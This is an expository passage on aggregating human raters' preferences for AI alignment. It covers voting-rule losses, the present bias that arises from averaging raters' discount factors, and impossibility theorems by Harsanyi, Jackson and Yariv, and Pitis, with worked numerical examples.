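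Another way to judge a pooling method is by how much utility it loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy the method produces. The paper's bounds depend on β, which measures how closely each rater's choices follow their own utilities. For large β, the distortion of RLHF is at least about β. With the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, the distortion can grow exponentially with β or be unbounded, depending on which comparison pairs the developer samples.

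An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has a distortion of about β/2, which is the best any method can guarantee. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the votes against those of any other policy. If no single answer can do this, the policy randomises. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) recommend the equivalent voting rule in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*. They illustrate the problem with the Borda count using five people's favourite colours and the same totals of 7, 6 and 2.

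These are worst-case guarantees, and the Borda count does better than Nash learning in the example with X, Y and Z. The Borda count picks Y, for a total discounted value of 6.9, while Nash learning would always pick X, for a value of 5.

### Other voting rules and other data

Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both of their conditions. It gives each response a Copeland score, which is the number of other responses it beats in a majority vote. It then fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing the highest-scoring response that the model can place there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The calculation is feasible, but the developer must know the majority's choice on every pair and which preferences are unanimous. The rule also replaces the usual loss with a long series of small optimisation problems.

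An and colleagues wanted rules that work with ordinary training. One of their losses approximates the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest labels. The loss for a label is σ(−Δ/τ), where Δ is the preferred response's score minus the other's. When τ is small, the loss is close to 1 if the model contradicts the label and close to 0 if it agrees. They proved that as τ shrinks to zero, the best fit approaches a Kemeny ranking, or the nearest equivalent that the model can represent. But a small τ also makes the loss nearly flat when two scores are far apart, so training may be slow to correct a large mistake.

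An and colleagues' second loss is meant to approximate Copeland scores, but its guarantee is weaker. They prove that the loss gets the direction of each pair right when that pair is considered alone, but not that the fitted scores rank all options by Copeland score. In simulations with five to nine options, both losses generally came closer to their target rules than Bradley-Terry did, although the Copeland loss was unreliable near ties. An and colleagues did not test either loss on a language model. Ge and colleagues showed that the Kemeny rule can violate the Pareto condition when rewards are linear, so it does not solve the problem of fixed features either.

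*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates the two conditions less often than Bradley-Terry on synthetic and real data. Running it efficiently with many responses is still an open problem.

Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual loss but change the data. They prove that linear rewards satisfy the Pareto condition, even for comparisons outside the training data, if the training comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length. Under these conditions, how well the model fits a given rater depends only on the length of its weight vector and the angle between that vector and the rater's own. If the model ranks some unanimous preference the wrong way, the developer can improve the fit for every rater by turning the model's weight vector towards that preference.

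In the loan example, this would put the value of next year's dollar between 30 and 70 cents. With three or more dates, however, the pooled weights may not match any single discount factor, which is how reversals over time arise. Assuming that chatbot answers cover all directions evenly is also an idealisation, because no real collection will do so exactly.

Majority consistency still fails under these ideal conditions, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable. If 51% of raters share one set of weights and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the model to follow the larger group completely, and a few raters changing groups can reverse the result. The same objection applies to the Copeland and Kemeny rules. In the original example, both rules pick X, so the two patient raters have no influence. If one impatient rater became patient, both rules would switch to Y.

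Another option is to combine separate estimates of each person's or group's utilities instead of pooling labels anonymously, as in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). If these utilities are linear in the same features, their weighted sum is too, so a single model can represent it. Giving the five raters in the loan example equal weight would value next year's dollar at 46 cents. The developer can also maximise the sum while limiting how much any person or group loses. Either approach requires knowing who gave each label and having enough labels from each person or group, and assumes that utilities can be compared between people.

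If rater identities are missing, a developer can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. When they mixed labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, the share of variation in scores explained by the responses fell to 0.53, compared with 0.89 and 0.77 for the separate datasets. Ranking responses by the low end of the range also reduced how often the reward model preferred harmful answers to prompts designed to elicit them, to 13% from 25% for a standard model.

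When raters differ in patience, penalising disagreement in this way also favours immediate outcomes, because raters agree most about those. In the example, the lowest valuations are 1 for X, 0.9 for Y and 0.36 for Z.

### Labels as evidence

The discussion above treats labels as votes, but developers often use them as measurements. If raters are judging whether an answer is correct, a rater who disagrees with the rest may be wrong, and there is no reason to give an error proportional influence. Fitting the most probable scores is then a sensible way to average out noise. Ge and colleagues accept this, and argue for voting conditions only where people disagree because of their values or priorities.

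Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- In extension, they apply the developer's own preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge. InstructGPT is an example, since its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and preferred raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.
- In evidence, raters help to establish a fact, which may be a fact about the world or about what a community believes.
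- In authority, a representative group of raters has some right to decide how the system should behave.

Disagreement means something different in each role. Coyne thinks a yes or no from the pooled raters is usually enough for extension and for facts about the world. A developer who wants to learn what a community believes should keep the percentage of raters who gave each answer, because the spread of opinion is part of the answer. For authority, the choice of aggregation rule is a question of fairness and legitimacy, and the voting conditions matter most here.

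Annotators can have more than one role in judging a delayed outcome. A builder knows better than Alice or Bob whether their roof will last another winter, but not how much they should give up now to have it repaired next year. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. For delayed outcomes, that would mean asking experts what will happen and the people affected how much the delay matters.

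The objection therefore limits where the voting results apply, but it does not justify fitting one Bradley-Terry score to raters with different discount factors. That would treat their differences in patience as random errors around a single true value, which does not fit the labels in the first example. Everyone prefers Y to Z, so if the raters were noisy judges of one scale, Y would have to be far above Z. X would then have to win many more votes against Z than against Y, but it wins 60% against both.

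## How mixing discount factors produces preference reversals

Even if a developer knows every rater's discount factor and adds up their valuations instead of counting votes, the resulting objective can still produce preference reversals. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of a two-person household, Constantine and Patience. They get the same benefit from anything the household receives, and both discount exponentially, Constantine with a factor of 0.5 per day and Patience with 0.8. The household picks the option with the larger sum of their discounted values.

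| Option | Constantine | Patience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units today | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 units tomorrow | 7.5 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 10 units tomorrow | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| 15 units in two days | 3.75 | 9.6 | 13.35 |

Offered 10 units today or 15 tomorrow, the household takes the 10. If both options are delayed by one or more days, it prefers the 15. So on Monday the household plans to turn down 10 units on Tuesday and collect 15 on Wednesday. On Tuesday it adds up the values again, gets 20 for the 10 units and 19.5 for the 15, and takes the 10.

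Neither person has changed their mind, since Constantine would take the smaller benefit at any delay and Patience would always wait for the larger one. But the total is higher for Constantine's choice when the smaller benefit is immediate, and higher for Patience's choice when it is delayed.

The reversal also depends on the household giving the two people equal weight on both Monday and Tuesday. The total violates stationarity, and an objective that violates stationarity but is time invariant must be time inconsistent. A reward model is time invariant if it stays fixed after training and always scores plans from the present onwards. Weights that shift over time can prevent the reversal, but they have drawbacks.

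### Why the pooled discount factor rises

With equal weights, the household's discount function is the average of the two people's:

D(t) = ½ · 0.5ᵗ + ½ · 0.8ᵗ

The ratio D(t+1)/D(t) is the factor the household applies to one more day of delay when the earlier option is t days away. For an exponential discounter this ratio never changes. For the household it rises:

| Days until the earlier option | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
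|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor for one more day | 0.650 | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.774 | 0.797 |
| Patience's share of D(t) | 50% | 62% | 72% | 91% | 99% |

Waiting for 15 units instead of taking 10 is worthwhile when the factor is above 10/15, or about 0.667, as it is from the second column onwards. The factor is an average of 0.5 and 0.8, weighted by each person's share of D(t). Constantine's part of D(t) halves every day while Patience's shrinks by only a fifth, so Patience's share grows and the factor moves towards 0.8.

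The same thing happens with any number of raters. If rater i has a positive weight wᵢ and a discount factor δᵢ between 0 and 1, the combined discount function is D(t) = Σ wᵢδᵢᵗ.

1. Rater i's share of the pooled weight at delay t is pᵢ = wᵢδᵢᵗ / D(t). The factor for the next step is F(t) = D(t+1)/D(t) = Σ pᵢδᵢ, which is the average discount factor under these shares.
2. One step later the factor is F(t+1) = D(t+2)/D(t+1) = Σ pᵢδᵢ² / Σ pᵢδᵢ.
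3. The difference is F(t+1) − F(t) = [Σ pᵢδᵢ² − (Σ pᵢδᵢ)²] / Σ pᵢδᵢ. The part in square brackets is the variance of the discount factors, which is positive unless all the raters have the same one.

In the household, the initial variance is 0.0225 and the average is 0.65, so F(t) rises by 0.0225/0.65, or about 0.035, in the first step. As t grows, the shares of all but the most patient raters shrink to zero, and F(t) approaches the highest discount factor in the group.

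Jackson and Yariv prove that any such weighted sum is present-biased for streams of consumption that everyone shares and values with the same utility function. The algebra above uses nothing specific to consumption, so it also applies to discounted rewards in reinforcement learning if the raters agree about the rewards and differ only in patience.

Other fixed weights change which decisions reverse, but some always do. For example, a developer might rescale the values so that a permanent benefit of 1 per day has the same total value for both people. This multiplies each person's values by 1 − δ, which gives Constantine five sevenths of the weight. The factor then starts at 0.586, and the household takes the 10 units even when they are one or two days away. When they are three or more days away, it prefers to wait, so it still makes plans that it later abandons.

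Averaging can exactly reproduce the standard models of present bias. If the raters' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of δᵗ is 1/(1 + t), which is hyperbolic discounting with k = 1. If 30% of raters care only about today and the rest have a discount factor of 0.95, the average for any later date is 0.7 × 0.95ᵗ, which is quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.7. Jackson and Yariv warn that a researcher who fits one discount function to a mixed population may find present bias even when nobody in it is present-biased. A developer who estimates discounting from pooled labels could make the same mistake.

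Many real raters do not discount exponentially. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) extends the result to them by comparing how quickly each person's impatience declines with delay. If the raters' discount functions differ and can be ranked in this way, impatience declines strictly faster in the weighted average than it does for the rater with the slowest decline. Pooling present-biased raters therefore does not cancel out their bias.

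### Weitzman's formula

Economists encountered the same effect when they considered how much to spend now on preventing climate damage centuries away. They usually describe patience with a discount rate r, which gives a benefit H years away a weight of e^(−rH). A low rate corresponds to a high discount factor. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used a survey of 2,160 economists, which asked what rate to apply to climate projects. The answers ranged from −3% to 27%. Weitzman averaged the discount factors that the answers implied and converted the average back into a single rate, R(H):

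R(H) = −(1/H) · ln[(1/n) Σᵢ e^(−rᵢH)]

Here n is the number of answers and rᵢ is the rate given by economist i. For small H, e^(−rH) is close to 1 − rH, so R(H) is close to the average rate. For large H, R(H) approaches the lowest rate. If m is the lowest rate and s is the share of economists who gave it, the average in the square brackets is e^(−mH) times a quantity that shrinks towards s. R(H) therefore approaches m − ln(s)/H, and the second term vanishes as H grows. Weitzman (2009) explains in *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* that high rates eventually drop out of the average because their discount factors shrink fastest, which leaves only the lowest rate.

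The method is named after the gamma distribution, which closely matched the spread of the answers. For a gamma distribution with parameters α and β, the formula simplifies to R(H) = (α/H) · ln(1 + H/β). In *Positively gamma discounting*, Freeman and Groom (2014) estimated α = 2.54 and β = 63.08 from the positive answers. They also worked out two simpler cases, each with only two opinions.

| Opinions | 1 year | 30 years | 100 years | 400 years |
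|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 5% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| 1% and 7% | 4.0% | 2.8% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Gamma distribution fitted to the survey | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

All three rows start at about 4%, but the rate falls much faster when opinions are further apart. The formula is very sensitive to the most patient respondent. If just one of the 2,160 economists answered −3%, averaging all the answers directly would make a benefit 260 years away count for more than the same benefit today. A reward objective built from a weighted sum has the same weakness, because a single rater whose discount factor is wrongly estimated as close to 1 can dominate its trade-offs about the distant future.

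For hyperbolic raters, Anchugina and colleagues show that the group's long-run k is the harmonic mean of the individual values, not the lowest of them. At the rates measured on the 27-question test, a pool with equal numbers of people and Claude or Gemini models would have a long-run k of about 0.0028 per day, well above the models' 0.0016 but much closer to it than to the human 0.013.

Whether averaging discount factors is appropriate depends on why the answers differ. The survey question was ambiguous, as Freeman and Groom point out. Some economists may have given an ethical view about how much future generations matter, and others a forecast of future interest rates. Asking more people does not reduce an ethical disagreement, so the spread of answers remains and the pooled rate falls steeply. Forecasting errors, by contrast, partly cancel out. If the n forecasts are independent and unbiased,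 with variance σ², the rate is

R(H) = r̄ − σ²H/(2n)

where r̄ is the average forecast. With many forecasters the rate hardly falls at all. Forecasts are rarely independent, but even if the whole survey contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would still be 72% of the short-term rate. With Weitzman's method it is 32%. The choice between the two interpretations changes the estimated social cost of carbon by a factor of three.

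Likewise, if Alice and Bob value the roof repair differently only because they disagree about how long the roof will last, the developer should combine their forecasts before discounting. Treating this disagreement as a difference in patience and averaging their discount factors would create a present bias that neither their preferences nor the facts support.

Economists also dispute the formula. Gollier argues in *Gamma discounters are short-termist* that no standard social preference supports using it in general to handle uncertain future interest rates. That criticism matters less when people disagree about patience, because the formula then restates utilitarian aggregation and is as defensible as the weighted sum behind it.

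A declining discount rate can also appear when people consume separately. Gollier and Zeckhauser (2005), in *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, study a group that divides its income efficiently among its members in each period. Impatient members take more of the income early, and patient members take more later. The group's discount rate is an average of the members' rates, with more weight on those who better tolerate changes in their consumption. If that tolerance grows with consumption, as economists usually assume, patient members gain weight over time and the group's rate falls. The rate rises if tolerance shrinks with consumption. The direction is therefore less certain than for a shared outcome, which more closely matches a reward model that gives each response one score for everyone.

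### Reversals in pooled labels

Raters' labels can contain the same reversal. Suppose Constantine and Patience each label the two pairs from the household example. Each picks the later option with the Bradley-Terry probability σ(d), where d, the margin for waiting, is the later option's value to that rater minus the earlier option's. This is equivalent to adding unit logistic noise to each comparison.

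| | 10 today or 15 tomorrow | 10 tomorrow or 15 in two days |
|---|---|---|
| Patience's margin for waiting | +2 | +1.6 |
| Probability that Patience waits | 88.1% | 83.2% |
| Constantine's margin for waiting | −2.5 | −1.25 |
| Probability that Constantine waits | 7.6% | 22.3% |
| Pooled share of labels for waiting | 47.8% | 52.7% |

Delay moves both raters' labels towards 50%, but Constantine's move faster because his margin halves with each day. A reward model fitted to these two pairs would score the later option 0.09 below the earlier one in the first pair and 0.11 above it in the second. With longer delays, the share of labels favouring the later option peaks at 57.9%, when the earlier option is three days away. It then falls back towards 50% because both options become nearly worthless to both raters.

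These figures are calculated from the choice model, not from human labels or a trained reward model. They depend on noise, which lets the strength of a preference affect how often a rater expresses it. Without noise, Patience would always choose to wait and Constantine never would, so the labels would be split evenly at every delay. Adding more exponential raters would not produce a reversal in noise-free votes either, because an exponential rater's choice between two dated outcomes doesn't change when both dates move by the same amount.

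For two raters with equal numbers of labels, the pooled share is above half exactly when their margins sum to more than zero. The labels therefore reverse wherever the household's total does, whatever the noise level, but the effect may be too small to detect. If the margins were ten times larger relative to the noise, both shares would be within a thousandth of a percentage point of 50%. With more raters, the labels can favor a different option from the total, because σ levels off and a very strong preference counts for little more than a fairly strong one.

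The calculation also assumes that the noise stays the same size as the outcomes move further away. A rater might instead judge relative differences, seeing 15 as 50% more than 10 however distant both are. If each rater's noise shrank in proportion to their discounted values, their choice probabilities would not change with delay, and the pooled labels would not reverse.

### A plan that the agent keeps postponing

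The household loses little by changing its mind. By Monday's valuation, it ends up with 13 units instead of 13.35. In an example from Pitis, repeated reversals are much more costly. An agent serves two objectives, work and play, and spends each day on one of them. A day of play earns 0.5 under the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 under the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted returns to compare plans:

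| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Playing today is worth 0.5 and working today 0.3. Seen from today, playing tomorrow is worth only 0.25, while working tomorrow is worth 0.27. But when tomorrow comes, the agent compares 0.5 with 0.3 again. If it replans every day with the same weights, it plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

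The objectives in this example reward different activities and have different discount factors. Reversals can therefore occur even when raters want different things, unlike in Jackson and Yariv's proof, where everyone wants the same things. Suppose Bob enjoys outings now and Alice wants savings for the roof. With similar numbers, the household assistant would pay for an outing every month and plan to start saving the next month. Each plan would look sensible to a reviewer, since it contains one outing followed by years of saving. Only a record of what the assistant had done would show that it never started saving.

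To carry out the best plan, the agent would have to remember that it already had its day of play. The daily rewards in the example are Markov, so the agent has no reason to treat the second day differently from the first. Pitis uses this to motivate a general impossibility theorem.

### Experiments with people

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose on behalf of a group show the same bias. Sixty participants at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices for groups of three people with different discount factors. The researchers assigned these factors by using blue, red and grey tokens to represent benefits in three successive periods. For a group member with discount factor δ, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one δ cents and a grey one δ² cents. Nobody had to wait for money, so the participants'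 own impatience, or doubts about being paid later, could not distort the results.

Participants saw what each option was worth to each member and did not have to do the discounting themselves. Their choices affected only other people's payments. In one pair of choices, the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 cents in every case:

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Total |
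|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 tokens in period 1 | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 tokens in period 2 | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 tokens in period 2 | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 tokens in period 3 | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of participants chose the 105 tokens from the first two options and the 160 tokens from the last two. Across all such pairs, 75% of participants were present-biased and only one of the 60 made the same choice every time. The others were either future-biased or had no clear pattern.

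Just under a third of participants chose as if they were only maximising the total, which mathematically implies present bias. The rest also tried to avoid large differences between members, though most gave this little weight. The experiment therefore suggests that a moderate concern for equality does not remove the bias.

Millner and Heal object that the experiment tests stationarity, not time consistency. Participants chose between fixed options and never revisited a decision. In a test of time consistency, a participant would choose between two streams of benefits, the group would receive the first period's benefit, and the participant would then choose again between what remained of them. Someone who preferred 105 tokens now but 160 tokens in the delayed pair might still keep to the delayed plan when its date arrived. Millner and Heal accept the results as strong evidence against stationarity,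 and they would expect anyone who takes different people's preferences into account to violate it.

For *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions*, Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon (2013) brought 60 people in Rennes, France, to three sessions spaced four weeks apart. Participants made some decisions alone and others in groups of five. In each session, the researchers found the sooner payment that a person considered as good as €100 four weeks later, or that a group considered as good as €500. They asked about the same dates in a later session to check whether the answer had changed. Individuals were impatient and tended to be inconsistent, but groups were patient and highly consistent.

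This result is consistent with the proof about weighted sums, because the groups decided by majority after members shared how they intended to vote, rather than by adding up their valuations. Discussion may have changed what members wanted, and a group that barely discounts the future will rarely reverse its choices. Raters usually label alone and never learn how others voted, so a developer who adds up their valuations is in much the same position as the participants in Jackson and Yariv's experiment.

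## What the impossibility theorems prove

The reversals described so far came from adding up raters' valuations with fixed weights. Several theorems limit how else a developer could combine the valuations to avoid these reversals. The oldest shows why weighted sums are hard to avoid. It does not involve time, but the theorem for reinforcement learning builds on it.

### Why pooling leads to a weighted sum

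Harsanyi's theorem, published in 1955, concerns choices between lotteries. It makes two assumptions:

- Every rater ranks lotteries by expected utility, and so does the pooled objective. Each outcome has a value, and a lottery is worth the average of those values, weighted by their probabilities.
- If every rater is indifferent between two lotteries, the pooled objective is indifferent too. This is the weak Pareto condition that Pitis uses, called Pareto indifference.

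The conclusion is that the pooled value must be a weighted sum of the raters' values, plus a constant:

W = c + Σᵢ wᵢ Vᵢ

To see why, suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Alice, to Bob and to the pooled objective. Option X is worth 1 to Alice, 0 to Bob and w_A to the pooled objective. Option Y is worth 0 to Alice, 1 to Bob and w_B to the pooled objective. Now take any other option Z that is worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob.

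1. A lottery with a 30% chance of X, a 50% chance of Y and a 20% chance of nothing is also worth 0.3 to Alice and 0.5 to Bob.
2. Both are therefore indifferent between Z and the lottery, so the pooled objective must be indifferent too.
3. The pooled objective values the lottery at its average, 0.3w_A + 0.5w_B, so this must also be the value of Z.

The same reasoning applies to larger values. If an option is worth 2 to Alice and 0 to Bob, a 50% chance of it is as good as X to both of them, so the option's pooled value is 2w_A.

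Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Pareto indifference allows them to be zero or negative, although stronger Pareto conditions make them positive. Their size also depends on the scale used for each rater, since doubling all of one rater's values and halving that rater's weight leaves the pooled objective unchanged. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) determines the weights with additional axioms. Under these axioms, the pooled objective rescales each person's values so that their worst option gets 0 and their best gets 1, then adds them up.

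However the developer chooses the weights, they must be the same for every option being compared. This causes problems when the options include both today's plans and tomorrow's.

### Theorems about consumption

Two theorems from economics cover pooling preferences over time, the first when each person has their own stream of consumption and the second when everyone shares one.

Zuber's *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) deals with private consumption and assumes that the pooled objective satisfies the Pareto condition, is time consistent and ignores past consumption. These assumptions imply that each person's valuation is a sum over periods and that the pooled objective is a weighted sum of those valuations. If the pooled objective is also stationary, everyone must discount at the same constant rate. Zuber's companion paper, *Can Social Preferences be both Stationary and Paretian?*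 (2011), draws the same conclusion about discount rates from stationarity and the Pareto condition.

When people consume privately, the plan that gets reversed can be about how to divide consumption between them. Suppose Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8, divide an income that arrives every day and cannot be saved. Each person's utility from a day's share is the logarithm of that share. If their utilities are weighted equally, the best plan on Monday is to split Monday's income evenly and give Patience 62% of Tuesday's, because she discounts Tuesday less than Constantine does. On Tuesday, the best plan under the same weights is to split that day's income evenly.

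Jackson and Yariv consider a common stream, which is closer to an assistant whose actions affect all its users. In their theorem, people discount exponentially and may value the same consumption differently. The pooled objective must vary smoothly with consumption and satisfy two conditions:

- Unanimity, their version of the Pareto condition. If everyone values one stream at least as highly as another, so does the pooled objective, and if everyone strictly prefers it, so does the pooled objective.
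- Time consistency, which they define in two parts. Adding the same first period to two streams never changes their ranking, and neither does changing any period in which the streams are identical.

The impossibility theorems prove that the pooled objective must use one person's discount factor. If everyone has a different discount factor, the objective must match that person's preferences entirely.

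The proof starts from a 1960 result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that an objective meeting the time consistency condition discounts exponentially with a single factor γ. The rest of the proof shows that γ is the discount factor of someone in the group. Suppose the household tries a compromise factor of 0.65, and someone proposes to change its plans by adding 42 units today, removing 130 tomorrow and adding 100 the day after.

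| Discount factor | Today | Tomorrow | Day after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, 0.5 | +42 | −65 | +25 | +2 |
| Patience, 0.8 | +42 | −104 | +64 | +2 |
| Compromise, 0.65 | +42 | −84.5 | +42.25 | −0.25 |

Both people want the change, but it lowers the compromise objective. A similar proposal creates this conflict for any compromise discount factor γ that nobody holds. Adding γ² units today, removing 2γ tomorrow and adding 1 the day after is worth γ² − 2γδ + δ² = (δ − γ)² to a person with discount factor δ. This is positive for everyone but zero under the compromise objective. If today's gain is made very slightly smaller, everyone still wants the change, but it lowers the compromise objective. Jackson and Yariv use a longer construction that also covers people who value consumption in different ways.

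The conflict arises only with three or more periods. With only two, or when each option is a single benefit on one date, an average discount factor can satisfy both conditions. Labels that compare only single dated benefits would therefore never reveal the conflict.

*Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) explains that Jackson and Yariv use "dictatorial" more broadly than usual, for any objective that matches one person's preferences in a given group. A rule that always adopts the preferences of the person with the median discount factor is dictatorial in their sense, even though a different group would have a different median. The theorem does not rule out such rules.

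The first part of Jackson and Yariv's definition of "time consistent" is really stationarity. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, point out that equating the two assumes time invariance, which Jackson and Yariv do not state in their definition. The proof rules out a stationary objective that respects unanimity and gives weight to more than one person's patience. An objective that does both can still be consistent with its earlier plans if it weighs delays differently at different dates.

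### Voting on plans

A group could also vote on each pair of plans instead of assigning numerical values. If the plans have benefits on several dates, majority votes can form a cycle. In an example from Jackson and Yariv, with numbers added here, three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1 compare three plans.

| Plan (today, tomorrow, day after) | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
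| A: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The least patient and the most patient people prefer B to A. The two less patient people prefer C to B. The two more patient people prefer A to C, which completes the cycle.

Jackson and Yariv prove that if a group of at least three people all value consumption the same way, but no majority shares a discount factor, majority rule will always produce a cycle over some set of consumption streams. They extend the result to many other voting rules, including weighted votes and supermajorities. The proof relies on a wide choice of streams, so there may be no cycle over a short list of them.

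Even when voters differ only in patience, the plan favoured by the person of median patience can lose a majority vote. Pakhnin shows this with three people deciding how to spread a fixed resource over three periods. Suppose someone proposes changing the median person's favourite plan by moving a little consumption from the middle period to the first and last. The least patient person gains from having more at the start, and the most patient gains from having more at the end, so together they outvote the median person. The same kind of change defeated the compromise discount factor.

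### The theorem for reinforcement learning

Pitis proves an impossibility theorem for agents that move between states and collect rewards. Raters rank prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there. The theorem has four axioms:

1. Expected utility. Each rater ranks lotteries over prospects by expected utility, and so does the pooled objective.
2. Time consistency. If the agent is about to take action a in state s, today's ranking of the policies it could follow afterwards must match the ranking after it has taken the action. This also applies to both the raters and the pooled objective.
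3. Pareto indifference.
4. Technical conditions. The rule must work for any raters who satisfy the first two axioms, whatever their discount factors, and every rater must be able to affect the result. No weight can therefore be zero, which excludes dictatorial rules from the start.

No pooled objective satisfies all four. The first two axioms imply that today's value is today's reward plus a discounted value for tomorrow:

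V(s, then a, then Π) = R(s, a) + γ · V(s′, Π)

Π is the policy the agent follows after action a, and s′ is the next state. If the next state depends on chance, V(s′, Π) is an average over the possible next states. The discount factor γ may depend on the state and action, but the theorem also covers the usual case of a constant γ.

The proof calculates the same difference in value in two ways. Suppose that after taking a given action in a given state, the agent could follow either of two policies, Π and Λ. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which raters 1 and 2 will value Π above Λ once the agent has taken the action. The immediate reward is the same under both policies, so it cancels out.

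1. Pool first, then look ahead. Today's pooled difference is the weighted sum of the raters' differences today. Each of these is tomorrow's difference multiplied by the rater's own discount factor, so the total is w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂.
2. Look ahead first, then pool. The pooled objective has its own discount factor, γ_Σ. Today's pooled difference is γ_Σ times tomorrow's, or w₁γ_ΣD₁ + w₂γ_ΣD₂.
3. The two results must be equal for every pair of policies. Choose a pair between which rater 2 is indifferent but rater 1 is not. Then D₂ is zero, and w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ.
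4. Choose another pair between which only rater 1 is indifferent. Then w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ.
5. Neither weight is zero, so γ₁ = γ₂ = γ_Σ. This contradicts the condition that the rule must work for raters with different discount factors.

Lotteries provide the pairs needed in steps 3 and 4. Suppose rater 1 values Π at +3 and a third policy, Ω, at −1, both relative to Λ, while rater 2 values them at −1 and +1. An even chance of Π or Ω is worth 1 more than Λ to rater 1 and the same as Λ to rater 2. A 25% chance of Π and a 75% chance of Ω is worth the same as Λ to rater 1 and 0.5 more than Λ to rater 2.

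In Pitis's example of work and play, a single γ_Σ would have to be both 0.5 and 0.9.

Unlike Jackson and Yariv's theorem, this one does not require the raters to share a consumption stream or agree about which outcomes are good. But it also assumes, beyond the four axioms, that the ranking of prospects does not depend on how the agent reached its current state. Pitis calls this Markov preference. The first two steps need it to justify using the same weights today and tomorrow. It plays much the same role as time invariance does for consumption streams. If the weights can change with the agent's history, γ_Σ no longer has to match both discount factors.

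These theorems concern ideal objectives, and their proofs involve no trained models. Pitis's theorem matters for a system that acts over many steps and replans with the same objective as it goes, but not for a chatbot that gets one score for a whole answer. Pitis also extends the result to systems that choose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, as language models in effect do. The justification for this extension is common practice, not principles of rational choice.

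### What each theorem assumes

| Theorem | Setting | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi (1955) | Lotteries | Expected utility, Pareto indifference | The pooled value is a weighted sum |
| Zuber (2011) | Private consumption streams | Pareto condition, time consistency, history independence, stationarity | Everyone has the same constant discount rate |
| Jackson and Yariv (2015), pooling | A common consumption stream | Exponential discounting by each person, unanimity, stationarity, independence of identical periods | The pooled objective uses one person's discount factor |
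| Jackson and Yariv (2015), voting | A common consumption stream | Majority rule, the same utility function for everyone, no majority with one discount factor | Some streams produce a cycle |
| Pitis (2023) | Reinforcement learning | Expected utility, time consistency, Pareto indifference, influence for every rater, any discount factors, history independence | No such objective exists |

A developer who wants to avoid reversals without following a single rater has to give up one of these assumptions:

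| Assumption to drop | What the developer can then do |
|---|---|
| Time invariance | Change the raters' weights with the date |
| History independence | Make the weights depend on what has already happened |
| Pareto condition | Use one shared discount factor and sometimes overrule a unanimous preference |
| Expected utility | Use something other than a weighted sum |
| Free choice of individual discount factors | Keep fixed weights, but only for raters who have, or to whom the developer assigns, the same discount factor |

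The first two ways to avoid the impossibility largely overlap. The weights need to depend only on elapsed time if each rater's discount factor is constant, but they also depend on the path the agent took if the discount factor varies with the state or action.

Dropping expected utility is the least promising way around the impossibility results, though there is a fairness argument for it. With equal weights, a weighted sum scores giving Alice 10 units of benefit for certain the same as tossing a coin to decide whether she or Bob gets them. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to reject expected utility for the pooled objective. Harsanyi's theorem would then no longer apply, and neither would Pitis's proof, which relies on it.

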